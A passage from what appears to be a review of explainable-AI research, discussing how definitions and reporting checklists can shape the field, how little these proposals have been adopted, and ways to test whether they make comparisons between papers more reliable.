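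Definitions can exclude useful work in the same way. A strictly causal definition would rule out an audit showing that a model's refusals are associated with ethnicity. Palacio and colleagues require an explanation to have a human reader, so they would classify an output that another program uses to monitor a model as verification rather than explanation. Reporting rules are less likely to exclude useful work, because authors who use a word in an unusual sense can comply by saying so.

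### Signs of adoption

Few researchers appear to have adopted any of these proposals. The clearest example is a review by Dembinsky and colleagues, which uses the handbook's terms but shares two authors with the handbook. Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal, "not as a community-ratified standard". Researchers apply parts of the robustness criterion, for instance when they reject heatmaps that look alike for trained and untrained networks, but they did so before Schuster and Boge formulated it.

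Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that earlier calls for better definitions and tests didn't lead to cumulative progress, so another checklist may not be enough. They want reviewers to treat careful definitions and evaluations as contributions in their own right. Reviewers mostly don't seem to do this yet. Stefanowski cites a survey of 381 papers, only 5% of which focused on evaluating methods in depth.

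There is also no good evidence that any of the proposals has made comparisons more reliable. Researchers could test this by giving readers pairs of papers, with completed checklists attached for half of the readers, and asking whether the two results conflict. They could also have independent teams evaluate the same methods with and without a shared protocol, and check whether the protocol makes the teams' rankings more similar.
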